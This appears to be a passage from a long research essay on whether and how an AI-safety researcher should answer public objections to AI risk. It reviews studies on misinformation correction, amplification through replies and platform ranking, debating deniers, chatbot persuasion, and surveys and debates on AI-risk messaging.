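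Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their political party. The strongest version of the warning also included true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: his political donations and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans and Donald Trump for Democrats.

Participants who received no warning lowered their agreement with the misconception by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who received the strongest warning lowered it by 0.86 points, or 28% less (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who received the strongest warning. A general statement that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party,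 had almost no effect.

The warned participants kept listening, and after the strongest warning they wrote more and argued more. That fits Nyhan and Reifler's idea that people defend themselves by arguing back. But ChatGPT still persuaded them on average, so the arguing made the answer less effective without making it backfire.

The 28% may be too low. Everybody in the experiment began by agreeing at least moderately with the misconception, so some of them would have agreed less the second time even without a conversation. If this accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20-point drop without a warning, ChatGPT's own effect was 1.00 point, and the 0.34-point reduction with a warning is 34% of that. DiGiuseppe and Robison had no group that skipped the conversation, so the true figure is uncertain.

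A listener who suspects AI companies of exaggerating the danger for their own gain may argue harder against a company researcher than against an academic who gives the same answer. But the experiment concerned party politics, and people may be more or less forgiving of a financial interest than of a partisan one. It also tested a chatbot, which can't resign or criticise its employer to prove its independence. The results suggest that a company researcher should expect to persuade suspicious listeners somewhat less, but not that she should keep quiet.

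The result for the general warning suggests that people care less about whether a source is perfect than about whether it is against them. If so, a company researcher loses little credibility by admitting that she may be biased, but she could lose more if a critic gives a specific reason to distrust her. She can limit the damage by using arguments that people can check for themselves. For example, nobody needs to trust her to see that a chess program can win without wanting to. But if she says that unpublished tests at her company have alarmed her, people have only her word for it and can reasonably discount it.

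Distrust might also lead people to treat a denial as evidence for what it denies. Psychologists have tested this with invented news reports, including one in which a city's spokesperson denies that building a stadium caused a budget deficit. When people explained such events in their own words, those who had read a denial were more likely to name the cause it ruled out than those who had read no explanation. On rating scales, however, the denials did not backfire. A company researcher who says, unprompted, that her warnings have nothing to do with attracting investors may therefore give some listeners the idea that they do.

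### What science corrections achieve on average

Most of this evidence suggests that corrections rarely backfire. But in a 2023 meta-analysis of 205 effect sizes from 74 research reports, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that corrections to false scientific claims were "on average, not successful". The average effect was 0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. The average fell to 0.11 after they fixed some coding mistakes and updated the data to 245 effects from 75 studies.

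In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) objected to what Chan and Albarracín had averaged. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 5.0 if they never saw it, 6.0 if they saw it, and 5.5 if they saw it and then a correction, with a standard deviation of 1. The correction lowered belief by 0.5, which counts as an effect of +0.5. But belief is still 0.5 higher than if people had never seen the claim, and Chan and Albarracín counted this difference as −0.5. The average of the two is zero, even though the correction undid half of the claim's effect on belief.

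Simmons compares this with a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had failed. He separated the two kinds of effect in the updated data and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while the remaining influence of the false claims was 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis.

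In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended combining the two kinds of effect. They mainly wanted to learn what makes some corrections work better than others, and because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, combining them made use of more data. They also suspect opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave ineffective ones unpublished, while those who study the persistence of false beliefs seem to leave out cases where little persisted. Combining the effects made the results look more balanced.

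These are reasons to use the combined figure to compare corrections with one another, but not to judge whether corrections work. Chan and Albarracín themselves say that zero means as much correction as persistence. They also say that a negative figure would signal a backfire, but that doesn't follow. If the correction in the example had lowered belief only from 6.0 to 5.7, the two effects would be +0.3 and −0.7, which average −0.2, even though people would believe the claim less than if nobody had corrected it.

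The disagreement is more about what the number means than about the arithmetic. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and got the same main results, though some of their further checks came out differently. Butler and colleagues thought that about 35% of the 52 papers they examined had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín counted only six of the same papers, or about 12%.

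The most relevant figure for the researcher's choice is the effect of corrections on people who have already seen the false claim, which Chan and Albarracín put at 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). With an effect of that size, about 65% of the corrected group would believe the claim less than the median person who saw it uncorrected. If ineffective corrections really are missing from the literature, the true average is lower. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much. Still, such a clear average benefit from correction would be surprising if backfires were common.

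### Which routes to worry about

Weak arguments are the best-supported cause of real backfire. Several experiments have found that poor arguments or evidence push people the other way, and listeners can have good reasons to respond like that. The researcher should therefore focus on finding out what sceptics like Fortnow actually claim and whether she can answer it.

The evidence that distrust of the speaker makes an answer less persuasive is stronger than any evidence for backfire in this field, but the evidence that distrust can make an answer strengthen the objection is mixed. Rudeness and hedging seem to matter less than whether listeners think the speaker is against them.

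Worldview ranks third because much larger experiments failed to reproduce the striking original finding, and unreliable questions can explain many of the apparent cases. Familiarity ranks last because its main evidence is an unpublished flyer experiment, and the effect did not hold up even when experimenters chose obscure claims and forgettable corrections to produce it. The researcher can safely repeat an objection once to answer it, if she has a good answer.

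## Does a public reply give the objection a larger audience?

If the researcher quotes the post about AI having no desires, most of her followers will see it for the first time. Her answer may convince every reader that the post is weaker than it looks and still leave those followers slightly more doubtful about AI risk than if she had not replied. Some may also look up the author, or repeat the objection to friends without her answer.

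### The case for silence

Journalists face the same choice when a hoax or an extremist slogan starts to spread. For *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media researcher Whitney Phillips interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the American news media, mostly about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 election. Phillips concluded that the coverage made these groups more visible and gave them legitimacy, even when reporters were openly critical.

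The report therefore advises journalists to check whether a story has passed a "tipping point", meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began. For a false story, one interviewee suggested also asking whether debunking it would teach the public something, whether readers could do anything about it, and whether the chance of dislodging the falsehood in some places is worth the risk of entrenching it in others. If the answer to all of these is no, the story isn't worth reporting yet.

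Joan Donovan and danah boyd call this kind of restraint "strategic silence". *Stop the Presses?* (Donovan and boyd, 2019) traces how American journalists developed codes for covering suicide and white violence, two subjects on which careless coverage can cause harm. Donovan and boyd want news organisations and platforms to practise "strategic amplification", which means taking responsibility for what they spread and what they leave out, but they don't recommend silence as a general policy.

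Denying a claim can also send people to look for it. In *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, a talk to journalists, boyd (2018) describes how conspiracy theorists promoted the term "crisis actor" for witnesses of mass shootings. They wanted news organisations to deny that the witnesses were actors. Once the denials appeared, searches for the term spiked, and people who searched found material that the conspiracy theorists had prepared. A phrase with few informative search results is called a "data void", and anyone can fill it.

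Staying silent can also do harm. Phillips warns that somebody else may cover the story badly, that the public may miss a chance to learn, and that the problem may not go away. Six years later, in *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (2024), Phillips added that some news outlets had learned the lesson "a little too well". They stopped repeating many of Donald Trump's false claims, which kept circulating among his supporters while other people no longer knew about them. Millions of people now get their news from platforms such as TikTok, so an editor who ignores a claim has less power to contain it.

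The case for ignoring little-known objections rests on interviews and examples, and most of the examples involve people who wanted attention and argued in bad faith. But someone who posts that AI has no desires may sincerely believe it. If researchers ignored every little-known objection, they would miss the good ones too.

### How replies change a post's reach

Replying to a post might lead the platform's ranking system to show it to more people. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) studied the recommendation algorithm that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023. For each user, the algorithm predicts the probability of various reactions to a post, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5.

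Suppose the algorithm gives a user a 10% chance of liking the post about desires, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. Counting only those three reactions, its score is

0.5 × 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.205

If the chance of a reply rises to 2%, the score rises by two-thirds, to 0.34. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in its August 2026 ranking weights. If the other two weights stayed the same, the same increase in the chance of a reply would still raise the score by about 42%, from 0.12 to 0.17.

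People who argue under a post may therefore help it spread. But the algorithm's score uses predicted replies, and Li and Gao did not measure how much an actual reply changes the prediction. A single reply probably makes little difference, though a long argument could make more.

It isn't clear that dubious posts depend on replies for their reach. In Li and Gao's data from the 2024 American election, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to posts from low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility sources with the same total number of reactions. *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024) found nearly the opposite during a health crisis. After accounting for other factors, false news posts drew more replies than true ones but fewer likes and reposts, perhaps because people were debunking them.

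Many false posts get no replies. *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (Ma, He et al., 2023) used a text classifier to find about 1.5 million tweets with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Only 18% of them had replies and let anyone reply. About a third of the replies to those tweets disputed the misinformation. If nobody else answers the post about desires, the researcher's reply could be the most attention it ever gets.

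A correction can reduce a post's reach when it is attached to the post. X's Community Notes, which users write and rate, appear directly below a misleading post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that attaching a note cut later reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. A note reaches people already looking at the post, so it brings the post no new audience. But the researcher's reply may also appear to her own followers, and many people who see the post will never scroll down to the reply.

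Ordinary comments seem to have less effect. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found that people who shared a rumour on Facebook were more likely to delete it if somebody commented with a link to Snopes, a fact-checking site. But the largest rumours received hundreds of these comments and kept spreading.

There is less evidence about quotation. In *Quote Tweeting*, Bastian (2023) reviewed more than 30 studies of quote posts. According to a summary that hongminhee shared online, the review found no evidence that quoting increases or decreases the spread of misinformation. That could mean quoting makes no difference on average, or that researchers haven't measured the effect well.

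A public reply may also affect what the person who receives it shares next. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021), experimenters replied with fact-check links to 2,000 people who had shared false political news on Twitter. The replies were polite, according to MIT News, but the recipients went on to retweet news that was lower in quality and more partisan, and their retweets contained more toxic language. So a reply could reduce belief in one claim and still increase the amount of bad material in circulation.

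Community Notes don't seem to discourage authors much either. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked the accounts behind 3,516 posts that had received notes and found no meaningful loss of followers. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), accounts drew fewer replies per post after their first correction, but the clearest drop lasted only a week.

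None of these studies measures how many people see an objection only because someone replied to it. The researcher can roughly estimate this by comparing the post's views with the number of people who usually see what she writes.

### Debating a science denier

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) describes six online experiments, with 1,773 people in total, that tested how hearing both a critic and a reply affects people. In five of them, people heard or read an interview with a man who opposed vaccination against "dysomeria", an invented disease. He argued, for instance, that nobody should be expected to take a vaccine unless it was 100% safe. The other experiment used arguments against action on climate change.

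Schmid and Betsch then randomly assigned people to get no reply or one of three replies from an advocate for science. A "topic" reply gave facts, such as the vaccine's safety record. A "technique" reply exposed the rhetorical trick, which here was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe. The third combined the two. People reported their attitudes and intentions before and after the debate.

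Across all the groups, the debate made attitudes towards vaccination or climate action less favourable (*g* = −0.32) and weakened intentions to act (*g* = −0.21). The harm was greatest when nobody replied. Compared with no reply, having an advocate present improved attitudes by 0.49 and intentions by 0.57. Replying with facts reduced the damage by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions, and exposing the technique reduced it by 0.31 for both. Doing both had no detectable advantage over doing only one.

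The table shows the average change in people's intentions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column averages the three kinds of reply, using the figures in Schmid and Betsch's supplement.

| Experiment | People | No reply | With a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vaccines, German students | 112 | −19.9 | −7.2 |
| 2. Vaccines, German public | 164 | −17.0 | −6.7 |
| 3. Vaccines, German public | 201 | −15.5 | −6.0 |
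| 4. Vaccines, Americans | 227 | −12.1 | −4.4 |
| 5. Climate, Germans | 148 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 6. Vaccines, Americans | 921 | −13.4 | −2.6 |

In the vaccine experiments, replies prevented 60% to 81% of the loss. In the climate experiment, intentions fell so little that replies had almost no loss to prevent. Betsch told Scientific American, for *How to Debate a Science Denier*, that the participants were German undergraduates, whom the denier hardly swayed.

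Schmid and Betsch found no backfire, even among the people they had most reason to worry about. When nobody replied, people with little confidence in vaccines lost 13 to 14 points more than people with high confidence. Replies seemed to help American conservatives more than liberals, and to help people with low confidence in vaccines at least as much as those with high confidence. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are less certain than the main results.

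One reply did noticeably worse than the others. In the third experiment, the advocate who exposed the denier's technique ended by saying that his claims were "not tenable", and intentions still fell by 10.6 points. People also rated that advocate's character more negatively than the other advocates'. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the sentence sounded too dismissive and dropped it from later experiments.

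They recommend that advocates take part if the debate will go ahead without them, unless the format isn't serious or the advocate's safety is at risk. If refusing would cancel the event, they think it better to refuse, because the debate usually did some harm even with an advocate present. They also warn advocates not to expect too much from taking part.

Schmid and Betsch had no control group that heard neither speaker, so some of the change may come from asking people the same questions twice. Their pooled results also cover only the minutes after the debate. They distinguish deniers, who accept evidence only when it suits them, from sceptics, who are willing to follow it. An advocate who exposed Fortnow's "technique" would be treating a sceptic as a denier.

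### A break-even rule

Donovan and boyd's definition of strategic silence, quoted in Seenthis' *Context collapses and strategic silences*, asks people with the power to amplify something to "weigh the benefits and costs". A simple rule can make that more precise. Suppose *E* people have already met the objection and will see the reply, and each gains *b* from it. Another *N* people meet the objection only through the reply, and each ends up worse off by *h*. The reply does more good than harm if

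*E* × *b* > *N* × *h*

"Worse off" should mean having less accurate beliefs, not being less worried about AI. If the objection is sound, newcomers gain from hearing it and *h* is negative, so the prospect of spreading it is not a reason to stay silent. The examples below assume the objection is wrong and ignore the time it takes to reply.

Forty people have seen the post about desires, and the researcher quotes it in a short correction to forty thousand followers who haven't. If all forty see the correction and each gains 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, about what Ecker and colleagues measured a week after their corrections, the total benefit is 40 × 0.5 = 20 points. They found a near-zero effect on people who had never met the claim, so we can set *h*, and therefore the harm, to zero. Under these assumptions, the rule favours quoting the post.

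But that conclusion is fragile, because there are a thousand newcomers for every person she helps. If each newcomer ended up worse off by more than 20 / 40,000 = 0.0005 points, the harm would outweigh the benefit. No experiment could detect an effect that small, so she can't rely on a near-zero average to decide whether to quote the post.

She could instead reply beneath the post without quoting it to her followers. If the same forty people saw her reply along with 200 newcomers, she would still help the forty with much less risk, and *h* could be as high as 0.1 before the harm outweighed the benefit.

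A podcast invites the researcher to debate a critic who will speak for half an hour. The episode would have 10,000 listeners, and the hosts will cancel it if she refuses. In Schmid and Betsch's largest experiment, a vaccine denier lowered people's intention to vaccinate by 13.4 points when no one replied and by 2.6 points when someone did. If the critic does as much damage as the denier, the reply prevents a loss of 13.4 − 2.6 = 10.8 points per listener, which is *b*, and leaves a loss of 2.6, which is *h*.

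| Listeners who already know the objection | Benefit (*E* × *b*) | Harm (*N* × *h*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,800 | 23,400 | Refuse |
| 3,000 | 32,400 | 18,200 | Accept |

The debate does as much good as harm if about 1,900 listeners, or 19%, already know the objection. With figures from the other four vaccine experiments, the threshold is between 36% and 40%. The calculation assumes that those listeners still feel the full effect of the objection and that hearing it again does them no further harm. If they have half forgotten it, the reply has less damage to undo, so more of the audience would need to know the objection already for the debate to do more good than harm.

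Schmid and Betsch's preference for cancelling the event therefore makes sense when most of the audience hasn't heard the objection. It is less convincing for people who follow AI closely, since many of them will have heard it already.

But if the podcast will interview the critic with or without her, all 10,000 listeners will hear the objection anyway, so they all count towards *E*. Only people who tune in because she is taking part count towards *N*. On the same figures, she would have to attract more than 41,000 such newcomers before her presence did more harm than good.

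### Claims that everyone has heard

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". That claim passed Phillips's tipping point as soon as he made it. Suppose 38,000 of the researcher's 40,000 followers have already heard it. A reply would do more good than harm unless the harm to each of the other 2,000 were at least 19 times the benefit to each follower who had already heard the claim.

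With so few newcomers, she should worry more about whether her reply adds anything. *b* is the difference her reply makes beyond what her followers would have heard anyway, and many other people will be responding to the president. There is also no argument in the word "hoax" for her to refute. She would probably help her followers more by explaining why some experts take the risk seriously and how much they disagree than by repeating that it isn't a hoax.

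For the obscure post, boyd's point about data voids suggests another option. She could put her answer on a web page that people will find if they search for "AI has no desires", without announcing it to her followers. Most people who search for the phrase have already met the objection, so the page reaches many of those who need an answer and few who don't. Anyone who hears the objection later and searches for it will find her answer as well as its supporters' version.

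### Answering in private

A private conversation exposes nobody new to the objection, so *N* is zero and even a small benefit passes the test. But the researcher can talk to only a few people this way. AI systems can hold many such conversations at once, and experimenters have used them to study how well private answers work.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories among 2,190 Americans who each believed one. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to persuade some of them that the theory was wrong, answering their particular reasons over three rounds. A control group talked to the AI about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations took an average of 8.4 minutes.

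Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points larger in the other. In the study with the larger drop, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not faded when Costello and colleagues asked those participants again ten days and two months later.

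This could leave people better informed only if the AI was right, and it usually was. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1.2% of participants (around 26 people) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Their belief did not fall significantly, but with so few people the estimate is too uncertain to show that the AI generally leaves true beliefs intact.

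These participants were also paid, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to debate a chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report that, in their own reading of the published conversations, the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some thought the AI was gullible, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". The average drop in belief is still large, but it doesn't show that some people rejected the source before considering the argument.

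Costello and colleagues did not test a written message against a conversation, so their results can't show that the back-and-forth mattered. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, made that comparison. They ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. In each, the AI argued against the participant's own position in one of four ways:

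- a single general message
- a single message written for that person's background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

Most of these moved people's attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. Neither tailoring the message nor having a conversation worked detectably better than the single general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. Argyle and colleagues could have detected differences of about two points, so they may have missed a small advantage for conversation, but probably not a large one.

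Costello and colleagues may have found much larger effects more because of the subject than the format. Conspiracy theories usually make factual claims that evidence can contradict, whereas people can agree on the facts about immigration and still want different policies. Costello's AI also began with the evidence each person gave, while Argyle's tailored messages used broader information about each person's background and beliefs. The objection about desires contains a factual error that a conversation could correct. Someone who thinks present harms deserve more attention than extinction is closer to Argyle's participants, and the researcher should expect to change that person's view only slightly.

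If most readers already know the objection, a public written answer will usually do more to persuade people than a conversation with one person. For the obscure post, she has good reason to write to its author privately first. She could ask what he means by "desires." If he is making Fortnow's argument about agency, the chess example won't answer it, and she will have learned that before quoting him to forty thousand people.

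## What have studies of AI risk messages found?

A handful of studies have tested arguments about AI risk itself on real audiences. Most are small and few have a comparison group, but they give some idea of how the researcher's listeners might respond.

### Counterarguments with no reply

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

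In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument, with no rebuttals. People mostly became less worried, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments were the cause and removed them from the second and fourth polls, where estimates rose overall. The table compares the first poll with the main one.

| Poll | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Left it unchanged | Share of movers who went up |
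|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterarguments listed (40 people) | 7 people (18%) | 21 people (53%) | 12 people (30%) | 25% |
| No counterarguments (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% | 57% |

The average estimate in the main poll rose by about 1.3%. If people in the first poll had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. So chance probably doesn't explain that split, but something other than the counterarguments might. The two rows come from separate polls, and nobody assigned people to them at random.

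The "unchanged" column is one reason to be suspicious of the contrast between the two polls. In the first poll, 70% of people changed their answer, twice the share in the main poll. The counterarguments may have given them more to think about. But AI Impacts also found that people changed their answers much more often when they used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button, since it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. If the polls used different mixes of these formats, the counterarguments were not the only difference between them. Another reason for suspicion is that the contrast is much larger than the slight disadvantage of leaving objections unanswered in the wider research on two-sided messages.

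The answers were noisy too. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, was rated the third most compelling of the eleven but was among the worst at raising estimates. Perhaps people agreed with it as a claim about music. The compellingness ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an argument made anyone more worried about extinction.

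None of the polls included answers to the counterarguments, so they can't show whether a rebuttal would have reversed the fall. They also don't show that the fall was a mistake, since some of the counterarguments may have been good.

### An evening at Harvard

At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book that Fortnow reviewed, summarised its case for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions for 35 minutes from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

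*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who answered a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates changed most among people who knew little about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
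|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The Harvard audience and the respondents to the first AI Impacts poll both met objections, but only the Harvard audience heard replies, and only it became more worried. The replies may not explain the difference, because the Harvard audience also spent an hour with an author whose book they had chosen to hear about, while the poll respondents read a short text online. Harvard had no control group and no second audience that heard the talk without the objections, so the rise in worry could have been larger or smaller if Kestin had left out the counterarguments.

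The audience was also unusual, because its median estimate was already between 40% and 60% before Soares spoke. The median was 5% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question without assuming that companies proceed unimpeded. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, so they are missing from the results, and they may have been less impressed by the talk than those who filled in both. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced any pressure to please him, but Kestin and Soares accept that anonymity can't have removed it.

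They also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had heard new, persuasive arguments there might think they had known little beforehand, while someone who heard nothing new might call themselves well read. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

Only two of the ten self-described experts moved down, which is weak evidence that experts became less worried. None moved up, which is a little more informative, because the chance of that would be about 1% if experts had been as likely to move up as the rest of the audience. Perhaps they already knew the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with questions like the one about language models. If so, the objections may have persuaded the two people best able to judge them.

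People also became more confident in their estimates. Confidence rose most among those with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. They may be right, but the survey didn't test whether people understood the arguments better, and an hour is a short time to become sure about a question that divides experts.

### A debate with two sceptics on stage

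Sceptics made their own case in the Munk Debate, a Canadian public event, on 22 June 2023, whereas at Harvard the moderator voiced the objections. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a win for the sceptics.

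The result is even less reliable than it looks. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first showed a figure of 61%, which they later corrected. If nobody had changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's opponents and only 44% of its supporters had answered the email, the second vote would still have come out at 64%.

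A net change of three points could also be the result of many people switching sides in both directions. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, but we can't tell from the totals how many did.

Von Wendt admits he is heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, and had expected them to win easily. He thought they lost ground because they didn't answer familiar rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology and things turned out fine. One reader said that when Mitchell argued a superintelligent AI would understand what we really want, Bengio and Tegmark could have replied that it might understand and not care. Another reader thought the sceptics had made the best points. If two attentive viewers disagree about which side had the better arguments, a vote can't show whether the audience moved towards the truth.

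### Long arguments between informed people

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records of predicting events) four months to exchange arguments, far longer than a debate allows, and rewarded them for sharing their best ones. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

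The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

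The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments explain only part of that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

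Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of their remaining disagreement, which was mainly about speed. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median worried participant gave 2045. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants. Most of these sceptics probably already accepted that a machine can be dangerous without desires, so the researcher wouldn't be telling them anything new by explaining it.

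They also differed over what counts as evidence. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, but would have changed their estimates if someone had shown that a real system had dangerous abilities, such as being able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. These views date from 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so the same people might give different estimates today.

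Eighty hours of discussion barely changed either group's views. But each group learned what the other believed and which events would change its mind, which is useful to anyone who wants to know where the disagreement lies.

The only randomised test of arguments for AI risk among experts was also inconclusive. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, including several common objections. Before reading anything, 42% agreed that AI as capable as the best human scientists is too far away to worry about, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Each expert then read one of three warnings about advanced technology, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and rated the statements again.

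One experiment compared different warnings about AI risk with one another and with a neutral article, but didn't vary whether a warning answered objections. Participants' views shifted slightly towards concern, though the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Field found a stronger link between experts' views and what they already knew. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is possible, and newcomers' views did shift most at Harvard. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it, so the same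 gap would appear even if nobody changed their mind because of what they read.

### The objections that people give

The forecasters and experts had thought about AI for a long time, but most of the researcher's audience won't have. The fullest account of what ordinary sceptics think is still the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities. Of the 1,101 people surveyed, 342 disagreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities sorted the reasons they gave, and some people gave more than one.

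| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is incapable of harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Rethink Priorities thought that many of the comments about control rested on factual confusions, such as the belief that a program can only do what somebody programmed it to do. The comments that AI is incapable of harm or has no body may rest on similar confusions. If nobody gave more than one of these three reasons, they add up to 14.4% of those who disagreed, or about 4.5% of everyone surveyed. This is a high estimate of how many people were confused, since some in the "control" group argued instead that governments could and would regulate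 AI.

The "not yet" group may be easier to answer than it looks. Many seemed to think nobody needs to worry about AI until it can cause extinction. The researcher can accept their forecast and reply, as Rethink Priorities also suggests, that preparing may take a long time. Some of their reasons are probably outdated too. One respondent doubted the danger because Apple's Siri couldn't reliably take dictation.

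The most common objection, that other problems matter more, is harder to rebut because it concerns priorities as well as facts. Younger people were more likely to raise it (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people), and many of the comments mentioned climate change.

Answering the stated reason also might not change anyone's view. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree, and that someone who gives up one objection may hold several others. It calls for experiments that correct these misconceptions and measure the effect on people's opposition.

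Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection from the first section that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In three randomised experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe didn't divert people's concern from present harms, which worried them much more in any case. This gives the researcher some evidence to use when somebody raises the objection. However, the experiments measured the worries of people who read headlines, not how governments or funders divide their money, and they didn't test whether hearing the evidence changes an objector's mind.

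Some campaigners would rather change the subject than answer objections. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages about AI by repeatedly picking the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last of six themes. The researchers conclude that existential risk doesn't engage the public, but a ranking can't show that, because one theme has to come last even if all six engage people. Changing the subject can also leave objections unanswered, since a listener who joins a campaign about jobs may still believe that AI can't be dangerous unless it has desires.

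### A chatbot that takes objections

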